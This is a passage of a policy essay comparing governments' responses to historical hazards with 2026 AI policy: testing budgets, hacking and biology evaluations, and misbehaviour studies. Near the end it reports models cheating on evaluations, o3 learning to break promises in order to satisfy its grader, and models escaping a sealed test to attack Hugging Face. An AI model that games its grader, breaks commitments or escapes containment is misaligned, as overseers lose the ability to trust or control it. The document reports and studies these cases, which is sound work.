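On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

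The employees' concern deserves more weight than an ordinary petition, because they see models that outsiders cannot test and many own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable. But a list of signatures, like the insurers' refusal to cover asbestos workers, does not show how likely the harm is. The executives' appeal is harder to interpret, because a rule that slowed every company would also protect those already in the lead.

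Trump's public response was inconsistent. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he met AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord, which he described as "tremendous self-policing". ABC News links the accord to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and notes that the administration has not explained how it will check whether companies comply.

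On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its other members. The task force's stated purposes are to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

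Britain's government has spoken more consistently about the danger, but it has not passed a law on frontier models either. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. He has indicated that such principles should come before a British bill, though a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September. The ozone negotiators also agreed on principles first, but they set a target date for a protocol.

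### What governments spend on testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years. A loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, raised the total to about $15 million. The $10 million was part of the $55 million that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received for AI research, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for the work to be fully funded.

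The British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80–90 million a year. The difference shows in the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

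In late June, before the Hugging Face incident, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called this sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House budget rules, which allowed no more than $20 million. Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, said she would have supported the larger amount. This is consistent with her earlier position, because a testing centre produces the kind of evidence she said was missing.

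An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money later, and the money has not arrived. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no sum for CAISI. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Congress has not settled the amounts for the rest of the year, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI has also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office.

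Under the break-even formula, such a budget should require little evidence. Suppose a major AI-assisted cyberattack would do $100 billion of damage, and a centre costing $100 million a year would reduce the chance of one by a tenth. The centre would be worth its cost if the annual chance of an attack without it was above 0.1 / (0.1 × 100), or 1%. If the centre reduced the chance by only a hundredth, the threshold would be 10%.

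But tests reduce the danger only if someone acts on the results. CAISI's findings hardly affected the June directive, companies may ignore its advice, and since June the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments. While that continues, r may be close to zero however much money Congress provides. Legal authority may therefore help the centre more than a larger budget would.

The main responses since 2023 fall into four groups, which differ greatly in cost:

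| Type of response | Examples | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | About $80–90 million a year in Britain; about $15 million in the United States in 2026 | Government experts can test models |
| Binding rules | EU duties from August 2025; California's SB 53; the directive of 12 June 2026 | The EU and California require assessment or disclosure; the directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models for a time |
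| Voluntary schemes | Testing under the order of 2 June 2026; the September accord | Companies decide whether to take part |
| Statements | The Bletchley declaration of 2023; Burnham's proposed compact | No company has to change anything yet |

Stronger evidence in 2026 led mostly to more voluntary schemes and statements. The only binding federal measure applied to a single company. Congress has not yet funded more testing, although hardly any members have argued against it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that there might be no action for a while, until "some people get hurt" and Congress suddenly takes an interest in CAISI.

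### The five questions

1. **When did the first credible warning come?** In 2023, from many of the people building the technology, though without a mechanism or a probability. Mythos provided a much more specific warning about cyberattacks in April 2026.
2. **When did the first costly action come?** On 12 June 2026, when the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. The European and Californian rules came earlier but cost companies much less. No government has yet spent on AI safety on the scale of the BSE or year 2000 programmes.
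3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** Companies' own tests showed growing ability in biology and hacking, and Mythos made the second hard to dismiss. A report of one weakness in Fable 5 immediately preceded the directive. The Hugging Face incident came afterwards.
4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** Anthropic lost sales, and its customers temporarily lost access to the models. Taxpayers have paid roughly $100 million a year for testing in Britain and the United States together.
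5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** Yes, from fraud and abusive images, and by July 2026 from a model that its developer had failed to control. Nobody had attributed mass deaths to AI, which is the harm that the warnings of 2023 were about.

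## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The US government restricted two AI models, apparently within days of learning about one weakness, whereas Britain took a century to ban asbestos. Most of the eight cases include several decisions that governments made on different evidence, so the table lists the 18 decisions separately. Governments adopted the proposed measure in 17 of them, and Congress refused it in the other.

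| Decision | First credible warning | Action | New evidence in between | Cost, and who paid | Harm already observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: US spray-can ban | 1974 | 1977 | No measured ozone loss | Producers lost their largest market; consumers lost little | None |
| Ozone: Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1987 | Antarctic hole, with its cause still in dispute | CFC makers and users; taxpayers in richer countries | Ozone loss, but no illness |
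| Asbestos: British dust rules | 1898 | 1931 | Survey of 363 workers | Little, because enforcement was weak | Lung disease and deaths |
| Asbestos: tighter British controls | 1898 | 1984 | Cancer studies, then a television film | Asbestos firms and removal contractors | Deaths from cancer |
| Asbestos: full British ban | 1898 | 1999, after a decision in 1998 | None shortly before | Little, because the market had shrunk | About 3,000 deaths a year |
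| Asbestos: first US ban | 1898 | 1989 | More than a hundred studies | $450–800 million expected from manufacturers and customers, before a court overturned most of the ban | Deaths from cancer |
| BSE: offal ban | 1989 | 1989 | None of importance | Little; the meat trade | Sick cattle |
| BSE: removal of older cattle | 1989 | 1996 | Ten cases of a new human disease | Most of £4.8 billion in crisis spending; British and European taxpayers | Ten human cases |
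| Pandemics: swine flu vaccination | 1976 | 1976 | Spread among recruits, but no further | $135 million from taxpayers; side effects for some of the vaccinated | One death |
| Pandemics: US bird flu plan | 1997 | 2005 | More deaths in Asia; the reconstructed 1918 virus | $6.1 billion from taxpayers | 62 deaths abroad since 2003 |
| Pandemics: US plan of 2021 | 2020 | Congress refused | COVID-19 | $65.3 billion requested | About a million American deaths |
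| Atomic bomb: full production | 1939 | 1942 | Calculations of critical mass; entry into the war | $2 billion from taxpayers | None |
| Reactors: new US rules | 1975 | 1979 | A near miss, then a melted core | Tens of millions of dollars at many plants; utilities and customers | One ruined reactor |
| Reactors: new Japanese rules | 2002 | After 2011 | A forecast for one plant, then the tsunami | Plant owners | Three melted cores; deaths during evacuation |
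| Reactors: German closures | 1986 | 2011 | Almost none about German reactors | €2.4 billion from taxpayers; more air pollution | Accidents abroad |
| Year 2000: US repairs | 1980 | By 1997 | Tests and inventories | About $100 billion, mostly from businesses | Minor errors |
| AI: testing institutes | 2023 | 2023 | None | £100 million at first in Britain; much less in the United States | None of the kind feared |
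| AI: restriction of two models | 2023 | 2026 | Mythos; a reported weakness in Fable 5 | Anthropic and its customers | Fraud and abusive images, but no mass deaths |

### Deaths and mechanisms

Governments adopted the spray-can ban, the Montreal Protocol, the offal ban, the bomb project, the American reactor rules and the year 2000 repairs before anyone had attributed a death to the hazard, despite the common complaint that governments act only after people have died. In other cases, deaths were not always enough to make them act. Asbestos killed people for most of the twentieth century before Britain banned it, and Congress refused to fund the 2021 pandemic plan during a pandemic.

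A weaker version of the complaint better fits the cases in the table. Before nearly all the expensive measures, officials could point to something that had already gone wrong, such as a hole in the ozone layer, a melted reactor core or a computer that failed its test. The main exception is the atomic bomb, which was expected to bring military power as well as protection. The spray-can ban is another exception, but it cost consumers very little.

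Agreement about how the hazard worked explains fewer of the decisions. It explains the bomb and the year 2000 repairs, because physicists had checked the calculations and programmers could reproduce the fault. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole, and Britain restricted beef before experiments had firmly linked BSE to the human disease. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had not protected the plant against a large tsunami, although it was already well understood that seawater would disable a generator in a basement.

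Evidence of what causes a hazard matters more for choosing a remedy. Governments agreed to halve CFC use when winds might still have been the cause of the ozone hole, in which case the limits would not have closed it. They agreed to a complete phase-out only after aircraft measurements had settled the cause.

### Substitutes and the people who pay

The best evidence that governments demand less proof of a hazard when substitutes are cheap comes from the United States in 1977, when the government banned CFCs in most sprays but not in refrigerators. The same officials were judging the same chemicals on the same evidence, and the main difference between the two uses was how much it would cost to do without CFCs.

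Substitutes help less if the companies that have to change cannot profit from them, as with asbestos. Leaded petrol, which is not among the eight cases, is another example. According to the European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation*, the petrochemical industry had less harmful alternatives to lead but did not adopt them, because the alternatives had no patent protection and would have greatly reduced profits. Governments later made lead less attractive by requiring catalytic converters and, in Germany from 1985, by taxing leaded and unleaded petrol differently. When the European Union banned leaded petrol in 2000, hardly anyone protested.

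Organizations do not always take a precaution just because it is cheap. The reactor maker Babcock & Wilcox could have sent operators new instructions for almost nothing, and TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors for far less than the cost of a sea wall.

Industries often resisted precautions when they would have borne most of the cost, as asbestos companies did for decades. California's governor signed an AI safety law only after legislators had dropped the provisions that would have cost developers the most. But Congress refused the 2021 pandemic plan even though no industry stood to lose from it. The AI directive of June 2026 put nearly all of its cost on one company and took effect immediately.

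The year 2000 repairs suggest that people resist paying for a precaution less when it protects them. The repairs cost more than any other measure in the table but met little organised resistance, because each business was mostly paying to keep its own systems running. Governments sometimes compensated people who bore the cost of protecting others. Britain paid farmers for their cattle, and Germany paid utilities for closing reactors early.

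### Rivals and war

The atomic bomb is the only case in which a government was preparing against an enemy in a major war. The war clearly made the American government more willing to spend, since after Pearl Harbor its spending grew much faster than the technical evidence. But Germany had been at war for longer and spent only about $4 million on uranium research.

Rivalry can also raise the amount of evidence a government demands before it acts. While fear of a rival's weapon gives a government a reason to build its own, a government that fears losing markets has a reason not to restrict its companies. The United States banned CFC sprays without waiting for Europe, but by 1985 it was no longer willing to act alone. The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by binding European producers too.

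### Visible events

Sudden events seem to influence governments more than they should. To test this, one needs an estimate of how much an event should change an official's mind. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the event = odds before × P(event if the danger is high) / P(event if the danger is low).

If the Rasmussen study's estimate was right, the chance of a melted core at an American power reactor by 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, was about 2.5%. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance was about 22%, or about nine times as high. An official who had given the higher rate a 10% chance before the accident, or odds of 1 to 9, should have raised it to about 50% afterward.

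The accident at Three Mile Island was evidence of a hazard, and regulators were right to respond. But the same sequence of failures had occurred in a near miss at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, and neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had given operators clear instructions afterward. The responses to the two events differed much more than the lessons engineers could draw from them.

Other events provided even less information about the hazard. Specialists learned nothing new about asbestos from the film about Alice Jefferson, so for them the ratio was close to one. Hurricane Katrina provided no evidence about bird flu, although it showed how badly the government might handle a disaster. Fukushima revealed little about German reactors. Each was still followed by measures that officials had already drafted or that many voters already wanted.

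Disasters do not usually have this effect, according to *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). The study compared 85 countries' exposure to floods, storms and other natural disasters between 2007 and 2011 with changes in their policies for reducing disaster risk over the following four years. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. Scores rose in 74% of the countries, but they did not rise more in countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters. If anything, they rose slightly less.

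Governments may overstate their progress when they assess themselves, and such broad scores can miss narrow reforms. Deaths in Japan were more than three times their long-term average in a period that ended in the year of the tsunami. Its overall score hardly changed, even though its nuclear rules became much stricter over the same years. The study is still a useful corrective to the table, which includes famous disasters that led to reform and leaves out most of those that did not.

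### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra examined whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters. They combined federal spending records with results from about 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of its permanent characteristics, such as lying on a hurricane coast.

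When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Payments to individuals had this effect, but money for collective purposes such as clearing debris did not. Spending on preparedness won no extra votes, even when officials started and finished a project within one presidential term.

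Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it reduced damage by about $7 in the next four-year election cycle and by about $15 in total. The government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average, so the best unfunded project might save less, but it would have to save far less before relief was a better use of the money.

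In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. They also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

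People can easily support prevention in a survey because they don't have to pay the tax, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state referendums devoted to preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of the eleven (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots. The difference amounts to less than one referendum, but there is no sign that prevention is unusually unpopular.

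The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom notice it. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted when they had to find out for themselves. A president who pays for a levee that holds gets little news coverage. Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports a survey experiment in which Americans were as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same researchers found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

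In the 2021 survey, even most Trump voters said the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19, so public hostility is a poor explanation for why Congress refused the pandemic plan.

### What persuades officials

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research changes what politicians do. In an experiment covering 1,818 Brazilian municipalities, they invited randomly selected mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so being invited raised it by about 4 points on average.

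In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials estimated the effect of a programme for young children and could then see the results of a real trial. On average, they moved their estimates towards the results and gave more weight to larger trials. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

These results are encouraging, but a reminder letter is about the easiest policy a mayor could adopt, because it costs little, upsets few people and brings in money. Hjort and colleagues say it is still unknown whether information would have the same effect on expensive policies. In the eight cases, information alone was most effective when the action was cheap, as with CFC sprays, or when owners could confirm a fault in their own computers.

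*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment comparing stories with expert information. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to invite about 7,300 US state legislators by email to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control group, and the facts were equally effective.

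The result suggests that advocates lose nothing by describing a single victim, as the makers of the asbestos film did. It does not show that stories work better than facts. The researchers measured clicks and attendance, and opening a fact sheet is a much smaller step for a legislator than voting for a costly law.

Attention to AI also seems to spread from the public to officials. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* found that public discussion of AI tended to come before discussion by federal policymakers. However, the public influenced policymakers on ethical questions only when it was discussing AI's economic effects.

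The largest feared harm may not be the most persuasive. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. After reading about different harms from AI, people were least willing to act on human extinction, which scored 14 out of 100. Politicians may respond differently when campaigners brief them in person. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by February 2026 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's statement, which mentions extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Signing it required little of them, though, and by December Britain still had no such law.

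### Thresholds for different measures

Governments generally accepted weaker evidence for cheaper measures:

| Type of measure | Examples | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | $6,000 for uranium research; the first AI testing institutes | Expert opinion |
| Cheap limits | CFC sprays in 1977; cattle offal in 1989 | A plausible mechanism, or an analogy with a known disease |
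| Costly limits | Halving CFC use in 1987; removing older cattle from food in 1996 | Observed damage with a probable cause |
| A complete phase-out | CFCs in 1990 | Observed damage with a proven cause |

The pattern is most convincing where one government or group of governments faced the same hazard throughout, as with CFCs and BSE. The pattern also matches Bradford Hill's advice to ask for more evidence when a false alarm would do more harm. The clearest exception is the swine flu programme, in which President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country after a single death.

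The law can also raise or lower the amount of evidence required. Congress lowered it between the American asbestos bans of 1989 and 2024 by no longer requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to choose the least burdensome measure.

Governments did not always pay for research first, even though it was the cheapest option. The European Environment Agency notes that British officials long relied on the assumption that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but nobody began to test it until 1989, three years after the disease was discovered. The research eventually showed that cows did pass it on. Experiments on whether scrapie could infect cattle began only in 1996, although scrapie was the favoured explanation for the epidemic. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food supply. Throughout this time, ministers cited the lack of evidence as a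 reason for confidence.

The experiments would have been cheap compared with even a small loss of beef sales, so cost cannot explain this neglect. Officials who have promised that a product is safe may not want to pay for a study that could prove them wrong. In other cases, research was a way to put off a decision, as with TEPCO's tsunami estimate.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The worst missed alarms in these cases did far more harm than the clearest false alarms. The swine flu programme cost less than $500 million in 2005 prices, and the vaccine probably killed about 30 people. Britain kept its ban on older cattle two years too long, which cost at least £600 million, less the cost of testing. Among the missed alarms, Gee and Greenberg cite a 1999 forecast that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over 35 years. Shareholders put the loss from Fukushima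 at 23.4 trillion yen, and economists put the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion.

The difference arises partly because a government can choose how much to spend on a precaution but not how much damage a disaster will do. If the 2021 pandemic plan would have halved the loss from another COVID-19, a government could pay for about 120 such plans, need only one of them, and still break even. If the plan would have prevented only a twentieth of the loss, the government could pay for about 12.

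These comparisons do not show that governments should act on every warning. The total cost of false alarms also depends on how many there are, and the eight cases include only a few. False alarms can also do damage that does not appear in a budget. Germany's reactor closures, which were at least an overreaction to the evidence about German plants, probably caused many deaths from air pollution. The warning of a German atomic bomb was a false alarm, but the response to it produced atomic bombs.

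The value of a correct alarm is also hard to estimate. CHE (2013), an American health and environment network, quotes a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers, while the US environment agency's figure was 280 million for the United States alone. The network also values the greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol avoided over two decades at €2,150 billion, assuming a price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The original argument for the treaty did not include this benefit.

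Estimating the cost of failing to act on a real hazard can still persuade a reluctant government. According to the European Environment Agency, American researchers had shown that lead lowered children's IQ. Economists then converted the lost IQ into lost earnings, which helped to convince the Reagan administration that phasing out leaded petrol was worthwhile. There was no such calculation for ozone or asbestos at the start, when the costs to industry were much easier to count.

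### How much eight cases can support

An explanation that is right for only 70% of hazards would still have about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of fitting eight independent cases. None of the explanations tested here fits all eight, and the cases are neither independent nor a random sample. For instance, Germany's reactor closures and Japan's new rules were responses to the same tsunami.

The table also has too few decisions to test this many explanations. It has 18 rows, but six influences that can each be present or absent produce 64 combinations. A reader who wants to believe that industry always decides the outcome, or that evidence does, can find several rows in support.

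The cases are better at ruling out absolute claims, since one counterexample is enough. They show that governments do not always wait for deaths before acting, and do not always act once deaths have occurred. Closely matched decisions can also show that a particular influence made a difference at least once. Cost affected how the United States treated sprays and refrigerators. A small number of unusual human cases affected British policy on beef, which changed within three months, and visible damage affected the responses to Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. No pair of decisions isolates the effect of war, because Germany and the United States differed in too many other ways.

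## Which demonstrations of AI danger could meet the thresholds and which could not

Officials adopted most of the expensive measures in the eight cases after something had already gone wrong, and they usually knew what they would be paying for. Four questions drawn from that record help to judge whether a demonstration of AI danger could meet the thresholds. Can the government's own experts repeat the demonstration? Do specialists agree on how the harm would come about? Is some of the harm already visible in that country? Is there a specific precaution with a known price?

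The answer to all four questions was yes for the year 2000 fault and no for the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol while the cause of the ozone hole was still disputed, so they may act even when one answer is no.

| Demonstration | Repeatable by government experts? | Route to harm agreed? | Harm visible at home? | Precaution with a price? | Closest parallel | Most it could plausibly release |
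|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, and rising | Yes, software repair | Year 2000 tests | Heavy spending on repair; cheap rules |
| Biology trials | Yes, but slowly | Partly | No | Partly | H5N1 bird flu before 2005 | Research; cheap rules |
| Misbehaviour in laboratory tests | Partly | No | No | Only for more research | Asbestos experiments on rats in 1911 | Research; disclosure rules |
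| Incidents outside the laboratory | No, but open to investigation | Partly | Yes, though minor | Yes, for reporting and testing | The near miss at Davis-Besse | Cheap rules; costly ones if the damage were serious |
| Warnings from developers' staff | No | No | No | No | Einstein's letter | Research |
| Forecasts of self-improving AI | Only with companies' data | No | No | No | The 2002 tsunami forecast | Research; disclosure rules |
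| A mass-casualty event | No, but open to investigation | If investigators can trace it | Yes | Depends on the cause | The ten cases of variant CJD | Costly limits |

### Hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them without help. It spent five months on its hardest range, Zero Energy, and consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security agency, on the design. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges but left none in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still broke in on every run they completed.

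GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

Some of the test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. All the runs took place on one network, so 12 successes there are weak evidence about other companies' networks. The lack of cloud systems and real users made the task harder, because it left fewer ways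 into the network. AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. AISI's result supports that rating for both Astra models.

Real attacks are also increasing. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, and the agency said AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Three weeks earlier its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber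 chief*).

These attacks and the Zero Energy result are evidence of different problems. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to hacking software that security testers wrote for their own use, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It found that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses. Martin reported that, at the time of Horne's warning, experts had seen AI uncover far more software flaws than before but had seen no matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Restricting Astra would therefore have done little to stop the attacks officials were seeing, but fixing old weaknesses would have stopped many of them.

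The case for software repair passes all four tests. As with the year 2000 fault, an organisation can look for flaws in its own systems, confirm them and work out what repairs will cost. AI also makes the work faster. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the team behind the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than it had fixed in the previous 15 months combined. The NCSC has called for urgent investment in resilience.

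Unlike the Year 2000 repairs, fixing the software flaws that AI models find has no fixed deadline and may never end, because each new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Organisations also have less reason to pay for the work, because customers bear some of the harm when a company leaks their data. A government might therefore have to require the kind of repairs that businesses made voluntarily in 1999. The evidence could plausibly support heavy spending, cheap rules such as deadlines for fixing known flaws, and limits on who may use a model for hacking. OpenAI already reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security specialists.

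### Help with dangerous biology

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they measure whether AI helps beginners with safer laboratory work that needs similar skills. The largest trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), but the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

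Many people had expected a larger effect. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But the trial was too small to rule out an important effect on completion. If AI had doubled the success rate, so that ten people finished with it and five without, the researchers would still have reported no significant difference, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in seven.

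Later work makes the result less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that on biology problems that could be solved at a computer, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners may also be the wrong group to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

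Nobody has yet published a large laboratory trial of 2026 models. In November the AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing rival in a small trial of written planning. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. Slow trials are a serious weakness when models improve so quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already available.

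The closest parallel to biology trials of AI models is H5N1 bird flu before 2005. Scientists knew that the virus was deadly, but not whether it would ever spread easily between people. AI models now have much of the relevant knowledge, but nobody has shown that they can give a beginner the practical skill. President Bush requested money after bird flu had killed 62 people abroad. Biology trials provide no such record of deaths, so they are more likely to lead to further trials, compulsory testing and stronger safeguards on what models will answer than to large spending. If they ever did lead to large spending, the money would probably go to defences that are also useful against natural outbreaks.

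Even a strongly positive trial might not alarm officials much, because it could be strong evidence of only a fairly small annual risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7%.

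### Misbehaviour in laboratory tests

Hacking and biology tests measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. Other studies test whether a model will act against its developers' wishes without being asked to.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way, and developers can't tell them apart with ordinary tests.

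*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research took early and late versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

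The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, which suggests that the model became more responsive to what the grader rewarded.

Critics can object that such tests are contrived. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, the documents were false, and the researchers designed the task to force a choice. They limit their claims to the kinds of coding work they tested, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Toxicologists face a similar objection when they give mice far larger doses than people receive. An artificial experiment can isolate a mechanism that would otherwise be hidden without showing how often it operates in ordinary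 use.

More realistic tests have the opposite problem, because a model may recognise them as tests and behave accordingly. Højmark and colleagues saw models do this when a prompt stated what the grader wanted, which is one reason they used training instead. There is also evidence from less artificial work. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites METR's finding that at least one in six successes by frontier models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. AISI found that every frontier model it tested either cheated or tried to.

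Government scientists could repeat part of Højmark and colleagues' work, because the team also studied gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, but they would need unreleased versions of o3 to repeat the main experiment. Specialists also disagree about whether a tendency to please graders could lead to a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate the cost of a fix that researchers have not found. Experiments on rats in 1911 provided a similar level of evidence. They led British inspectors to press for better ventilation, but the government made no rules until it had surveyed the workers. Evidence that models misbehave in the laboratory could plausibly persuade governments to fund research and make rules that give outside testers access to unreleased models.

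### Incidents outside the laboratory

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as contrived, because the victim was a real company. But the behaviour resembled what researchers had seen in tests. According to CNAS, OpenAI had given the models a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment, and they broke out to look for the answers. OpenAI seems not to have noticed until Hugging Face described the attack publicly about a week later.

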